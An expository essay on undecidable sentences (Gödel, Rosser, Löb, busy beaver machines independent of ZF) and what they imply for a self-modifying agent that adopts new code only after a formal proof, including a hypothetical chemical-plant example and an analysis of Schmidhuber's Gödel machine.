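# Undecidable Propositions and an Agent's Decision to Modify Itself

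## What it means for a sentence to be undecidable

A self-modifying agent is a program that chooses actions and can also replace the code it uses to choose them. One proposal for keeping such changes safe is that the agent adopts new code only after proving, in a formal theory of mathematics, that the new code is safe or better than the old. In 1931 the logician Kurt Gödel showed that theories of this sort, if they are free of contradiction, leave some sentences of arithmetic neither proved nor refuted. Logicians call such a sentence undecidable in the theory. Questions about what a program will do can be translated into sentences of arithmetic, so the safety of a change to the agent's code can depend on an undecidable sentence. In that case the change is either safe or unsafe, but the agent cannot prove which within its theory.

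What an agent does without a proof depends on its design as well as on logic. It still does something, even if it only keeps running its old code, and that default may be wise or foolish. It helps to distinguish what is true of the new code, what the agent's theory proves about it, and what the agent does.

### Theories and proofs

A theory T consists of a fixed set of axioms and rules of inference. A program must be able to list the axioms, and T must be strong enough for whole-number arithmetic with addition and multiplication. Two standard examples are Peano arithmetic (PA), which adds induction to a few basic laws about numbers, and ZFC, the usual axioms of set theory, which suffice for nearly all ordinary mathematics. A proof in T is a finite sequence of formulas, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier formulas by one of the rules. The last formula is a theorem of T.

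Checking a proof is mechanical, so a program can go through all finite strings of symbols in order of length and print the last line of each one that is a proof in T. If the program runs forever, it prints every theorem of T and nothing else.

The requirement for both addition and multiplication matters because some weaker theories can prove or disprove every sentence in their language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* gives the arithmetic of addition alone as an example. An agent would gain little by using that theory instead, since it cannot describe how an arbitrary program runs.

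T is consistent if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so its proofs are worthless as a guide to action. T is sound if all its theorems are true. Soundness implies consistency, but a consistent theory can still have false theorems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in his blog post *Rosser’s Theorem via Turing machines*, compares this to believing in a giant purple boogeyman on the moon, a false belief that may still fit with everything else the believer holds about boogeymen.

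### A program that may never halt

Goldbach's conjecture is the claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. For example, 8 = 3 + 5. A short program can search for an exception. For each even number n, starting from 4, it tries every prime p below n and checks whether n − p is also prime. If no p works, the program prints n and halts; otherwise it moves on to n + 2. The program runs forever if and only if the conjecture is true.

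If the program halts, even at some enormous n, its run is a finite calculation. The axioms of T are enough to reproduce that calculation line by line, which gives a proof in T that the program halts. If the program never halts, no finite part of the run can establish this, because the next even number could always be the exception. A proof would need a general argument about primes, and the axioms of T may not be enough for one. So "this program halts" is provable in T whenever it is true, but "this program never halts" may be true and unprovable in T.

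So if Goldbach's conjecture were undecidable in T, it would be true, because T would refute it if it were false. Poonen (2012), in *Undecidable problems*, makes the same observation about polynomial equations. Assume that ZFC is consistent and that its theorems about whole numbers are true. Then there is a specific polynomial with integer coefficients for which ZFC proves neither that it has an integer root nor that it has none. The polynomial has no integer root, because substituting one and checking the arithmetic would give a proof in ZFC that a root exists.

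The asymmetry also affects how far one can rely on a theory that is consistent but possibly unsound. Such a theory never proves that a halting program runs forever, because it would also prove that the program halts, which is a contradiction. It may, however, prove that a program halts when the program actually runs forever, and watching the program run would never expose the error.

Many requirements for an agent have the same form as Goldbach's conjecture. Suppose a program simulates the agent after a change to its code, together with a model of its surroundings, and a mechanical test checks each step for harm. "At no step does harm occur" then means that a search for a harmful step never halts. Logicians classify this kind of step-checkable safety property as Π₁. Any violation would occur at some finite step, and T would prove that it does. So if a property of this form is undecidable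 in T, the agent is in fact safe, to the extent that the model of its surroundings is right.

Other claims about programs behave differently:

| Claim about a program | If it is true | If it is false | If it is undecidable in T |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never does harm (step-checkable) | T may have no proof | T refutes it | The claim is true |
| It eventually finishes its task | T proves it | T may have no refutation | The claim is false |
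| It eventually answers every request | T may have no proof | T may have no refutation | The claim may be true or false |

In the last row, if the program never answers some request, T may be unable to prove that it never will. If the program does answer every request, T can confirm each answer separately and still lack a proof that covers them all. A mathematical example is Goodstein's theorem, which states that every sequence of numbers in a certain class eventually reaches 0. PA does not prove it. Claims that a change is useful, and not merely harmless, often take this form, and their undecidability alone does not show whether they are true.

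### Undecidable sentences and undecidable problems

Computer scientists mostly use "undecidable" to describe an infinite class of yes-or-no questions that no single program answers correctly in every case. This definition doesn't refer to a theory. Poonen points out that a single question can't be undecidable in this sense, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. Whether the Goldbach program halts is therefore a trivially decidable problem, even though the sentence saying that it halts could be undecidable in PA.

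The standard undecidable problem is the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program eventually halts on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case, and the course notes *Self-Reference and Uncomputability* give a short proof. Suppose that a program TestHalt always answered correctly. Then we could build another program, D, which takes the text of a program P and uses TestHalt to find out whether P halts when run on its own text. D loops forever if the answer is "yes" and halts if it is "no". Now suppose we run D on its own text. If D halts, TestHalt must have answered "no", and if D loops forever, TestHalt must have answered "yes". Both answers are wrong, so TestHalt cannot exist. Rice's theorem extends the result to nearly every question about what programs compute.

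A search through proofs connects the two meanings. Suppose that T is sound and settles every question of the form "does program P halt on input x?" Then a program could solve the halting problem by listing the theorems of T until either "P halts on x" or "P never halts on x" appeared. One of the two must appear because T settles every case, and it must be true because T is sound. Since no program solves the halting problem, every sound theory leaves some of these questions unsettled, and in fact infinitely many. If only finitely many were unsettled, as Poonen notes, a program could store the right answers to those and search for proofs in all other cases.

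Because of the asymmetry between halting and not halting, each unsettled case is a program that runs forever, although T does not prove that it does. In *The 8000th Busy Beaver number eludes ZF set theory*, Aaronson describes an explicit example that he and Adam Yedidia constructed, a Turing machine (the simple abstract computer that Turing used in his proof) with 7,918 states. If ZFC is consistent, it does not prove that this machine runs forever. The machine does run forever if a certain stronger theory is consistent.

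### Gödel's sentence and Rosser's

The search argument yields an incompleteness theorem, but only for sound theories. *Self-Reference and Uncomputability* states the argument for consistent theories, which leaves a gap, because a consistent theory with false theorems may prove "P halts" about a program that runs forever, and the search then returns a wrong answer. Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, in the form J. Barkley Rosser gave it in 1936, requires consistency rather than soundness. Every consistent theory strong enough for arithmetic leaves some sentence of its language neither proved nor refuted.

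In his own proof, Gödel assigned a number to every formula and every proof, so that "this is a proof of that formula" became a relation between numbers that T can prove or refute in any given case. He then constructed a sentence G for which T proves that G holds if and only if T has no proof of G. Popular accounts often render G as "I am not provable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy advises caution about this reading, because the construction yields only an equivalence between two sentences.

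Suppose T proves G. That proof is finite and can be checked within T, so T also proves "T has a proof of G". By the equivalence, T then proves the negation of G, which makes T inconsistent. So if T is consistent, it has no proof of G, and since G holds exactly when T has no proof of it, G is true.

If T refutes G, then T proves that some number encodes a proof of G, but also proves, for each particular number, that it does not encode one. Such a theory is unsound but may still be consistent. Gödel excluded this case by assuming ω-consistency, which is stronger than consistency and weaker than soundness. *On Gödel's "Much Weaker" Assumption* (2022) explains that consistency alone makes Gödel's sentences unprovable, but they could still be refutable.

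Rosser removed the extra assumption by changing the sentence. His sentence R is true if and only if, for every proof of R in T, there is a shorter refutation of R. Suppose that T proves R. Then T also proves that a refutation shorter than this proof exists. Only finitely many strings are shorter, so T can check them all. If one of them is a refutation, T proves both R and its negation. If none is, T proves that no shorter refutation exists, which contradicts what it has already proved. Suppose instead that T refutes R. Then T proves that R has a proof with no shorter refutation. Such a proof can be no longer than the known refutation, so a finite search again ends in a contradiction. A consistent T therefore neither proves nor refutes R.

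### Consistency and Löb's theorem

The consistency of a theory T bears directly on whether to trust it. Let Con(T) be an arithmetical sentence that expresses this consistency, such as "no number encodes a proof in T of 0 = 1". Gödel's second incompleteness theorem is that a consistent T does not prove Con(T).

The proof reuses the first half of the argument about G, which showed that if T is consistent, T does not prove G. That argument used only elementary facts about finite strings of symbols, and T is strong enough to carry it out, so T proves "if Con(T), then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which it cannot do if it is consistent. The result depends on expressing "provable" in the ordinary way. If the definition of "provable" includes Rosser's comparison of proofs with refutations, T does prove the corresponding sentence about its own consistency, as the Stanford Encyclopedia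 of Philosophy explains.

Con(T) has the same form as Goldbach's conjecture, since it means that a search for a proof of 0 = 1 in T never halts. If T is sound, Con(T) is true but undecidable in T. A theory that is consistent but not sound can wrongly prove that such a search halts. For example, adding to PA the axiom that PA is inconsistent gives a theory that is consistent, because PA does not prove Con(PA), but the added axiom is false. An agent reasoning in this theory would conclude that the search for a proof of 0 = 1 in PA halts, and would never derive a contradiction that revealed the mistake.

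The lecture notes *The Unprovability of Consistency* observe that a proof of Con(T) in T would reassure nobody, because an inconsistent theory would also prove its own consistency. The greater loss is that no weaker theory can prove Con(T) either. The second theorem therefore rules out David Hilbert's hope of securing all of mathematics from a small, unproblematic part of it.

The theorem also explains why T cannot prove a "never halts" sentence by the reasoning used in the Goldbach case, where the sentence's undecidability shows that it is true. T does prove that if it has no refutation of the sentence, the sentence is true. To conclude that the sentence is true, T would also have to prove that it has no such refutation. But an inconsistent theory refutes every sentence, so this would amount to proving that T is consistent, and by the theorem, a consistent T cannot prove its own consistency.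 An agent that accepts only what T proves therefore cannot infer that the sentence is true from its undecidability, although someone who reasons about T with further assumptions can.

An agent that acts on proofs in T would like assurance, for each sentence φ, that φ is true if T proves it. This is weaker than a general guarantee. The soundness schema consists of the sentences "if T proves φ, then φ", one for each sentence φ. If T is sound, all of them are true. Löb's theorem, which Martin Löb proved in 1955, states that T proves "if T proves φ, then φ" only when T already proves φ.

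In those cases the assurance adds nothing, since it follows from φ alone. For example, unless PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, it does not prove even "if PA proves Goldbach's conjecture, then Goldbach's conjecture is true", which seems the least one could ask of a theory that mathematicians trust. The second incompleteness theorem is the special case where φ is 0 = 1 and the assurance amounts to Con(T). Löb's proof uses provability where Curry's paradox uses truth. In that paradox, a sentence that refers to its own truth seems to prove that Santa Claus exists.

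### What undecidability leaves open

A sentence undecidable in T can be proved in other theories, trivially in one that adds the sentence to T as an axiom. Some proofs are not trivial. Reuben Goodstein proved his theorem in 1944 by methods that go beyond PA, 38 years before Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that PA does not prove it. Gerhard Gentzen derived Con(PA) in 1936 from a stronger form of induction than the one in PA. But adding an axiom to T still leaves other sentences undecidable. For example, if ZFC with Con(ZFC) as a further axiom is consistent, it does not prove its own consistency.

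A sentence can be undecidable in a system and still be knowable. Gödel, in *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems*, remarked that his sentence, though undecidable in the system, is decided by reasoning about the system from outside. That reasoning assumes the system is consistent, so anyone who doubts its consistency may doubt the conclusion. But most mathematicians accept PA, and with it Con(PA), on grounds other than a proof in PA.

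Some undecidable sentences are true or false, while others may not be. The continuum hypothesis, a claim about the sizes of infinite sets, is undecidable in ZFC if ZFC is consistent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports no indication of whether it is true, false or perhaps without a truth value. Sentences about how a program runs are either true or false. For example, an agent's new code, run in a given simulated world, either reaches a harmful state at some definite step or is harmless in that world, even if T has no proof of which.

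## A rewrite that is safe exactly if the agent's theory is consistent

Suppose an agent runs the pumps of a chemical plant and reasons in a theory T. Its designers offer it a rewrite that would cut the plant's energy use by a tenth. The new code runs the pumps as well as the old, but it also contains a routine the plant doesn't need. In idle moments, the routine goes through all finite strings of symbols in order of length and checks whether each one is a proof in T of 0 = 1. If the routine ever finds such a proof, it opens every valve and floods the plant.

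A sensible agent would ask for the rewrite without this routine, but the example is simple enough that we can work out fully what is true of the new code, what T proves about it, and what the agent does under different rules.

### What T proves about the new code

Let S be the sentence "the new code does not flood the plant at any step". Assume that the rest of the new code is harmless and that T proves this. If T is inconsistent, some finite string is a proof of 0 = 1, the routine reaches it after finitely many steps, and the plant floods. If T is consistent, there is no such string, and the routine runs forever without effect. So the rewrite is safe exactly if T is consistent. This argument uses only elementary facts about the code, so T can reproduce it and proves "S if and only if Con(T)".

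If T is consistent, it does not prove S, because a proof of S would yield a proof of Con(T), which the second incompleteness theorem rules out.

T might still prove that the rewrite is harmful. By the same equivalence, a refutation of S would be a proof that the search for 0 = 1 halts. If T is consistent, the search never halts, so T would have proved something false. A consistent but unsound theory can do this. One example is PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent. This theory contains PA, so it also proves its own inconsistency. An agent that reasoned in it would prove the false claim that the rewrite floods the plant, and would turn down a harmless improvement.

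From here on, we assume that T proves no false halting claims. This assumption is weaker than soundness, but it implies that T is consistent, because an inconsistent theory proves every halting claim. Under this assumption, S is true and undecidable in T.

### Three rules for deciding

The agent might adopt a rewrite only if it finds a proof in T that the rewrite is safe. It might instead adopt any rewrite unless it finds a proof in T that the rewrite is harmful. Or it might search until it finds a proof of one or the other, and act accordingly. S is undecidable whichever rule the agent follows, because undecidability depends only on S and T.

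If the agent searches without a limit, it never reaches a decision under any of these rules, because T neither proves nor refutes S and there are always more strings to check. If the agent instead stops after checking every string of up to a million symbols, it keeps its old code if it requires a proof of safety, and adopts the new code if it requires a proof of harm before it will refuse. The rule of searching until T settles the matter does not include a limit. A designer who adds one must also specify what the agent does on reaching it, and the rule then becomes one of the other two, or a different rule such as "ask a person".

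| Rule | The offered rewrite | A harmful rewrite whose proofs of harm all exceed the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt only on a proof of safety, with a search limit | Keeps the old code and loses the energy saving | Keeps the old code |
| Adopt unless there is a proof of harm, with a search limit | Adopts the new code and saves energy | Adopts the new code, which later does harm |
| Search until T proves safety or harm | Never decides | Keeps the old code, after a search of unknown length |

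If the agent searches endlessly in the background while the old code runs the pumps, an observer sees the same behaviour as if the agent had refused the rewrite. If the pumps are stopped until the agent decides, they never restart.

Adopting a rewrite unless T proves harm gives the best result here, but only because this rewrite happens to be safe. T has a proof of harm for every harmful rewrite, but the shortest one may be far beyond the limit. The busy beaver number BB(k), which Yedidia and Aaronson discuss in *A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (2016), is the largest number of steps that any halting Turing machine with k states takes when started on a blank tape. BB(4) is 107, and *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (2025) establishes that BB(5) is 47,176,870. A machine with six states can run for a number of steps that has more than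 36,000 digits, and then halt. A rewrite could use such a machine as a timer and behave well until the machine halted.

No program can compute BB(k) for every k, because such a program would solve the halting problem. One could run any machine with k states for BB(k) steps, and if it hadn't halted by then, it never would. For a similar reason, no program can compute, from the length of a rewrite, a limit large enough for the search to catch every harmful rewrite of that length. If one could, a finite search through proofs would settle every halting question.

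A real plant closes long before such a timer runs out. If the agent only needs to know that the new code does no harm in its first 10 billion steps, T can prove or disprove this by a finite calculation. S is undecidable because it requires the code to be safe forever. However, the obvious proof for a limited period is a record of the whole run, which takes at least as much work as simulating the new code for that period.

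### Why the agent never learns that its question is undecidable

As with Goldbach's conjecture, anyone who knows that S is undecidable in T can conclude that S is true. This suggests another rule, under which the agent adopts a rewrite if its step-checkable safety property is undecidable in T. The rule would never permit a harmful rewrite, but an agent that accepts only what T proves could never apply it.

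To apply the rule, the agent would have to prove in T that T does not refute S. As before, this would amount to proving Con(T). Proving in T that any other sentence is unprovable would also amount to proving Con(T), so a consistent T does not prove even that it has no proof of 2 + 2 = 5.

An exercise in *The Unprovability of Consistency* leads to the same conclusion through Löb's theorem. Suppose T proves "T has no proof of φ". A conditional is true when its first half is false, so T also proves "if T proves φ, then φ". By Löb's theorem, T then proves φ. But whenever T proves a sentence, it also proves that the sentence has a proof in T, so T proves both "T has a proof of φ" and "T has no proof of φ". An agent that found a proof in T that T has no proof of S could therefore derive a contradiction in T, and the flooding routine would eventually find one too.

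T does prove "if T is consistent, then T does not prove S", because the second incompleteness theorem is itself provable in T. After each stage of its search, the agent can also prove that none of the strings it has checked is a proof of S in T. But it has no proof that T is consistent, and without one it cannot rule out that a longer string is a proof of S.

An instruction such as "if the question turns out to be undecidable, keep the old code" never takes effect if the agent waits for T to prove the question undecidable. The designer has to make the fallback depend on something the agent can observe, such as a clock or a count of the strings it has checked. An engineer who trusts T can see that the rewrite is safe, but only by relying on Con(T), which T does not prove. One could give the agent Con(T) as a further axiom, or let it act on a high probability that T is consistent, but either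 way it would no longer be acting only on what T proves.

This is easy to overlook when designing an agent. In a story on an internet forum, an agent was instructed to search for a proof, at most a million characters long, that a certain sentence was consistent with its model of the world, and then to act on the result. A reader objected that if the agent's theory T is consistent, the search fails for every sentence, sensible or absurd. Any contradiction that follows from T alone also follows from T with the sentence added, so a proof that the enlarged theory is consistent would also prove Con(T). If T were inconsistent, the agent might find the proof, but its proofs would deserve no trust. The writer accepted the objection and had the agent search for a proof of the sentence itself instead.

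The same reader warned against letting an agent assume whatever is consistent with its theory. If S is undecidable in T, S and its negation are each consistent with T, so the agent would assume both that the rewrite is safe and that it floods the plant. The author replied that the agent in the story did not use this rule.

### Goals that may be undecidable and false

The inference from "undecidable" to "true" works only because any flood would happen at a definite step. It fails for a goal such as "the agent eventually completes every task", as two variants of the new code show.

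In the *cautious* variant, the code responds to task number n by checking all strings of up to n symbols. If none of them is a proof in T of 0 = 1, it completes the task. Otherwise it stops working permanently. In the *stuck* variant, the code completes its first task only after it has found a proof in T of 0 = 1, and handles all other tasks normally. T proves that the cautious variant completes every task if and only if T is consistent, and that the stuck variant does so if and only if T is inconsistent. T can neither prove nor refute its own consistency, so the sentence "the code eventually completes every task" is undecidable for both variants, although it is true of the cautious one and false of the stuck one. Even an agent that learned that the sentence was undecidable would not know which kind of code it had.

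These variants contain the same artificial search as before, but there are also natural examples. Suppose the code handles task n by computing the Goodstein sequence starting at n until it reaches 0. Goodstein's theorem implies that the code completes every task, but an agent that reasons in PA cannot prove this.

A deadline turns the goal into a step-checkable property. If the code must complete each task within an hour, any failure can be detected once the hour has passed. A requirement of this form is therefore true if it is undecidable in T. The drawback is that the agent must reject some code that would finish, but late. For example, T proves that the cautious variant would fail the requirement, because the number of strings it has to check grows with n until the work takes more than an hour.

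### Machines that ZFC cannot settle

The argument so far has assumed that S is either true or false, because the new code either floods the plant at some step or never does. When T is ZFC, people have written out the search routine in full, so the question is about a specific machine. The version in Aaronson and Yedidia's paper has 7,910 states.

The most direct construction would be a machine that applied the axioms and rules of ZFC in every possible way and halted if it found a contradiction. Yedidia and Aaronson thought this would need a huge number of states, so they instead used a statement about graphs that the logician Harvey Friedman had devised, which implies that ZFC is consistent. Their machine halts if and only if the statement is false. They wrote the program in Laconic, a simple programming language of their own, and translated it into a Turing machine.

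Friedman's statement made the result depend on further assumptions. Aaronson notes in *Three announcements* that the argument needed a large-cardinal axiom, an assumption about very large infinite sets that goes beyond ZFC. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* adds that the machine relies on a result of Friedman's that has no published proof. Within weeks, Stefan O'Rear had built machines that avoid these assumptions by searching directly for a contradiction in set theory. The direct approach also needed fewer states. O'Rear's first machine had 1,919, and he soon reduced this to 748.

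By August 2025 the record was 432 states, and it fell four more times between 11 and 21 October 2026. The smallest machine now known has 215 states. BusyBeaverWiki attributes it to Vladimir Reshetnikov and links to a Rocq file that he produced with the AI system Claude. Rocq is a program that checks proofs. The result concerns ZF, which is ZFC without the axiom of choice, but the two theories prove the same sentences about whether Turing machines halt. If ZF is sound, neither theory proves that this machine halts or that it runs forever.

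For comparison, *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* describes a machine with 25 states that searches for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture. A Turing machine with 215 states and two tape symbols has only 430 instructions. A harmful routine of this size would be easy to miss in a large program, but an agent that read the code carefully could recognise what it does.

The value of BB(215) would be enough to settle whether the machine halts, because if it has not halted after that many steps, it never will. BusyBeaverWiki credits Oscar Cunningham with observing that PA, with the true value of the relevant busy beaver number as an extra axiom, therefore proves the consistency of the theory in question. It follows that ZF, if consistent, does not prove the value of BB(215). ZF does prove the value of BB(5), and Aaronson has conjectured that it fails to prove the value of BB(n)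 for some n no greater than 20.

*Frustration-freeness is decidable but unprovable* (2026) uses the same kind of machine to construct a model in physics. It first translates the machine into a set of square tiles, with rules about which tiles may lie next to each other. The tiles can cover an infinite plane if and only if the machine never halts. It then defines a grid of quantum particles in which two neighbours have zero energy exactly when the corresponding tiles fit together. Physicists call such a system frustration-free if one state of the whole grid gives every pair its lowest energy at once. This system is frustration-free if ZFC is consistent, but ZFC does not prove that it is frustration-free. The grid is infinite and as contrived as the flooding routine, so the result doesn't show that undecidability affects any real material.

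### Whether halting questions have definite answers

A full description of a machine does not prove that the sentence "it never halts" has a truth value. Perhaps such sentences resemble the continuum hypothesis, which may not have one. In *Is CH a definite mathematical problem?*, the logician Solomon Feferman (1997) called the hypothesis an inherently vague problem, though he regarded statements about the natural numbers as completely definite. He described his view of the hypothesis as a "gut feeling" with a basis in history and philosophy. Mathematicians had repeatedly failed to settle it, and a result of Azriel Levy and Robert Solovay appeared to block a large class of proposed solutions. Another difficulty was saying what the hypothesis is about. The standard answer relies on Gödel's view that sets exist independently of us, which Feferman did not share.

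The case for treating halting differently from the continuum hypothesis is that each stage of a run is a finite object, and a fixed rule determines the next stage. The continuum hypothesis concerns arbitrary infinite sets of numbers, and no rule or description specifies most of them.

Feferman also held that one may use classical logic about a subject only if the subject is definite (Zicchetti and Fischer 2024). Classical logic includes the law of excluded middle, which says that every sentence of the form "A or not A" is true. Feferman considered set theories that assume this law only for statements whose variables range over sets already given, such as the set of natural numbers. A theory of this kind proves that every program either halts or never halts. He conjectured that it would not prove "the continuum hypothesis holds or it does not", and Rathjen (2016) proved the conjecture in *Indefiniteness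 in semi-intuitionistic set theories*. This shows that Feferman's division between definite and indefinite subjects is consistent. It is weaker evidence that the division is correct, because he had built the special treatment of numbers into the theory.

In *The set-theoretic multiverse* (2011), the set theorist Joel David Hamkins argues that there are many universes of sets, all fully real. The continuum hypothesis holds in some universes and fails in others, and set theorists know how to get from either kind to the other. Hamkins considers the question settled by this knowledge. He also doubts mathematicians' confidence that "1, 2, 3, and so on" describes a unique structure. Giuseppe Peano proved that his axioms for the natural numbers describe only one structure, but the proof refers to all sets of natural numbers, so it works only relative to a background concept of set. Two universes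 with different background concepts can contain different versions of the natural numbers and different arithmetical truths.

According to *The Copernican Multiverse of Sets* (2020), one principle of this view is that every universe has natural numbers that are nonstandard from the perspective of another universe. Nonstandard numbers are larger than any number reachable by counting up from 0. When T is ZFC and ZFC is consistent, ZFC does not prove Con(ZFC), so some structure satisfies ZFC together with "ZFC is inconsistent". In that structure, the flooding routine finds a contradiction and floods the plant, but only at a nonstandard step, while in other structures it never does. If no universe has the only correct version of the natural numbers, it is unclear whether the rewrite is simply safe.

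Hamkins and Ruizhi Yang go further in *Satisfaction is not absolute* (2013). They prove that two models of set theory can have the same natural numbers but differ in which arithmetical sentences are true. The same programs still halt in both models, because a number can encode a complete halting run and the models have the same numbers and arithmetic. The sentences whose truth differs have nonstandard length, so nobody could write one down.

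*Randomness, pseudorandomness and models of arithmetic* (2012) defends the usual view that the natural numbers have no alternatives. It argues that every nonstandard version contains the standard numbers as its initial part, so we should take the natural numbers to be that part. Hamkins could reply that identifying this part already requires a definite notion of "finite", which is the point in dispute. The argument is therefore convincing only to someone who thinks we understand "finite" without relying on a concept of set.

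In *A natural model of the multiverse axioms* (2011), Victoria Gitman and Hamkins show that if ZFC is consistent, a collection of countable models of ZFC satisfies Hamkins's principles. This answers the charge that the view is incoherent, but it gives a believer in a single universe no reason to change their mind, since all those models can exist within one universe.

A more serious difficulty is that one cannot hold both that S is definitely undecidable in T and that no claim that a program never halts is definitely true. "T does not prove S" means that a search through the proofs of T never finds a proof of S, so it is itself a claim that a program never halts. The assumption that ZFC is consistent has the same form. If such claims have no definite truth values, neither does the claim that S is undecidable in T. Hamkins can accept this and say that undecidability also varies between universes.

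Intuitionists accept "A or B" only if there is a way to find out which holds, so they do not assert that every rewrite either does harm at some step or never does. They do not claim that some rewrite is neither safe nor harmful, since that would be a contradiction in intuitionistic logic too. They can also accept the inference from undecidability to safety. If the new code flooded the plant at some step, T would refute S. So if T does not refute S, the code does not flood the plant at any step, which is all that S means. This argument does not use the law of excluded middle, so an intuitionist who trusts T has the same reason as anyone else to call the rewrite safe.

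Under all of these views, a flood at a step one can reach by counting is a matter of fact. If the new code floods the plant at its billionth step, it does so in every universe, and an intuitionist can verify it by running the code. The dispute is only about the claim that the code never floods the plant. An agent needs that claim to guarantee safety for all time, but not to keep a plant dry for thirty years.

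## The Gödel machine, which rewrites itself only after a proof

Schmidhuber's *Gödel Machines* (2003) describes a general design for an agent that may rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that searches for proofs, but only after proving that the rewrite is useful. The agent must prove that switching to the new code is worth more than continuing with the old, so a proof that the new code is safe isn't enough. Much of the difficulty lies in comparing the value of the two options.

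### How the machine works

The machine has a single life of discrete time steps. Its memory holds a clock, its inputs, its outputs and its software. The software initially consists of a problem solver, which can be any ordinary program for acting in the world, and a proof searcher. The machine's goal is to maximise a utility function, typically the expected sum of all rewards from the present step to the end of its life.

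The proof searcher works in a theory T, whose axioms describe the machine and its situation:

- how each hardware instruction changes the memory
- what each instruction and output costs, which inputs count as reward, and how these add up to utility
- how the environment responds to outputs, which may be no more than a set of probability distributions that includes the right one
- what the memory contained at the first step, including the machine's own code
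- the usual laws of arithmetic, probability and strings of symbols.

A program can contain a description of its own code without circularity, because some programs print their own text. T contains arithmetic, and a program can list T's axioms, so the incompleteness theorems apply to T.

The searcher runs programs that write proofs, and it gives more time to short programs than to long ones. Each program w has a probability P(w), which falls by a constant factor with every additional instruction. In round i, the searcher runs every program whose probability is at least 2⁻ⁱ, for up to 2ⁱ × P(w) steps. A very long proof can therefore turn up early if a short program prints it. Schmidhuber shows that the search takes at most a constant factor longer than the fastest suitable program w, but this factor is about 1/P(w). With ten possible instructions and a suitable program of 20 instructions, it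 is about 10²⁰.

These programs can extend a proof only through a few built-in instructions, such as "copy this axiom" or "apply this rule", so they cannot produce a faulty proof. One instruction adds a theorem stating the current contents of part of memory, which lets the machine reason from what it observes and gain theorems as inputs arrive. But each such theorem records a finite fact, and finite facts alone do not establish that a search runs forever.

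A program that writes a proof also proposes new code. A single bit, the switchbit, determines whether the machine hands control to that code at a time t₁ or carries on as before. The proof has to end in what Schmidhuber calls a target theorem:

u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 1) > u(state at t₁ with switchbit = 0)

Here u is the utility function. Once a proof ends in such a line, a checking routine makes sure that t₁ is still in the future, sets the switchbit to 1, waits until t₁ has passed, and starts the new code. The new code can overwrite everything except the memory that the hardware reserves for the clock and the inputs.

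The right-hand side of the inequality covers everything the old machine would do if it kept running, including any rewrite it would find later. So the machine should not accept the first small improvement if it is about to find a much better one.

### Why the search does not paralyse it

A Gödel machine's problem solver keeps running while its proof searcher works. Suppose the machine runs the chemical plant and considers the rewrite that floods the plant if T is inconsistent. Suppose also that a flood at any time would cost more than the energy savings could ever be worth. A target theorem for this rewrite would then imply that the new code never floods the plant. If T is consistent, it does not prove this, so the search continues without result and the old code keeps running the pumps.

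The machine is less rigid than this suggests, because only the switch to new code requires a proof. The initial problem solver may be a learning program that changes its behaviour by trial and error. Schmidhuber mentions one from his earlier work, the success-story algorithm, which lets a program modify itself and later undoes modifications that have not been followed by faster reward. With such a solver, the machine could adopt helpful or harmful changes whose benefit or harm T cannot prove. The proof requirement therefore protects the machine only against bad rewrites that go through the proof searcher.

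The search also takes computing time from the solver, and the machine keeps searching unless it proves that it would do better to stop. It can sometimes prove this; Schmidhuber notes that the machine may delete its proof searcher if the highest reward comes from repeating one simple action as fast as possible. But it cannot justify stopping by proving that an endless search would find nothing, since that would again amount to proving Con(T).

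### What the optimality theorem guarantees

Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem assumes that T is consistent. It states that any rewrite the machine carries out after proving a target theorem is globally optimal, in the sense that starting the new code now has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce other code later. The proof takes a few lines because the theorem largely repeats what the machine has already proved. If waiting for another rewrite were better, the right-hand side of the target theorem would be larger than the left.

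In the theorem, the new code is "globally optimal" only relative to what this particular machine would otherwise have done, given its utility function, axioms, search procedure and remaining time. It need not be the best possible program. A machine with a poor search procedure may adopt mediocre code and still satisfy the theorem, since it would not have found anything better. The theorem also holds trivially for a machine that never proves a target theorem.

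Assuming that T is consistent is also not enough in general. T's proof of a target theorem guarantees that the theorem is true only if T is sound, at least for sentences of this kind. Suppose T includes the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, and some new code only searches for a contradiction in PA, with a reward larger than all others combined if it finds one. A machine with an unlimited lifetime could prove in T that this code is the better choice, adopt it, and never receive any reward, even though T is consistent. A false axiom about the environment, such as one stating that a certain valve never sticks, could mislead the machine in the same way.

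*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that a scheme for introspective self-improvement is equivalent to the Gödel machine and inherits its guarantee. That guarantee covers only changes backed by a certified proof, so its value depends on how many useful changes have such a proof.

### Improvements the machine must ignore

Schmidhuber acknowledges that even with unlimited computing power, the machine "must ignore those self-improvements whose effectiveness it cannot prove". He adds that one can construct environments and utility functions for which it never proves any target theorem. He also concedes that perhaps only trivial improvements are provably useful if one takes Rice's theorem as the standard.

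He does not think this matters much in practice, because Rice's theorem is about programs with infinitely many possible inputs, and a machine with a limited life meets only finitely many events. A time limit helps, as in the plant example, but the machine has to finish its proof early enough to benefit from it. It therefore cannot trace the rest of its life step by step and needs a shorter, more general proof, which may not exist in T.

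Schmidhuber's other answer is that if there is no proof that a rewrite is useful, "then humans cannot do much either". If "no proof" means no proof in T, the code that computes Goodstein sequences is a counterexample for a machine that reasons in PA, because mathematicians can prove that this code completes every task and the machine cannot.

A designer could give the machine ZFC, but the same problem would arise for a rewrite that is safe exactly if ZFC is consistent. Schmidhuber allows the machine to change its axioms, but his example only adds theorems it could already derive. This shortens proofs without letting the machine prove anything new. Humans presumably have limits too, but those limits need not match those of the theory the machine was given.

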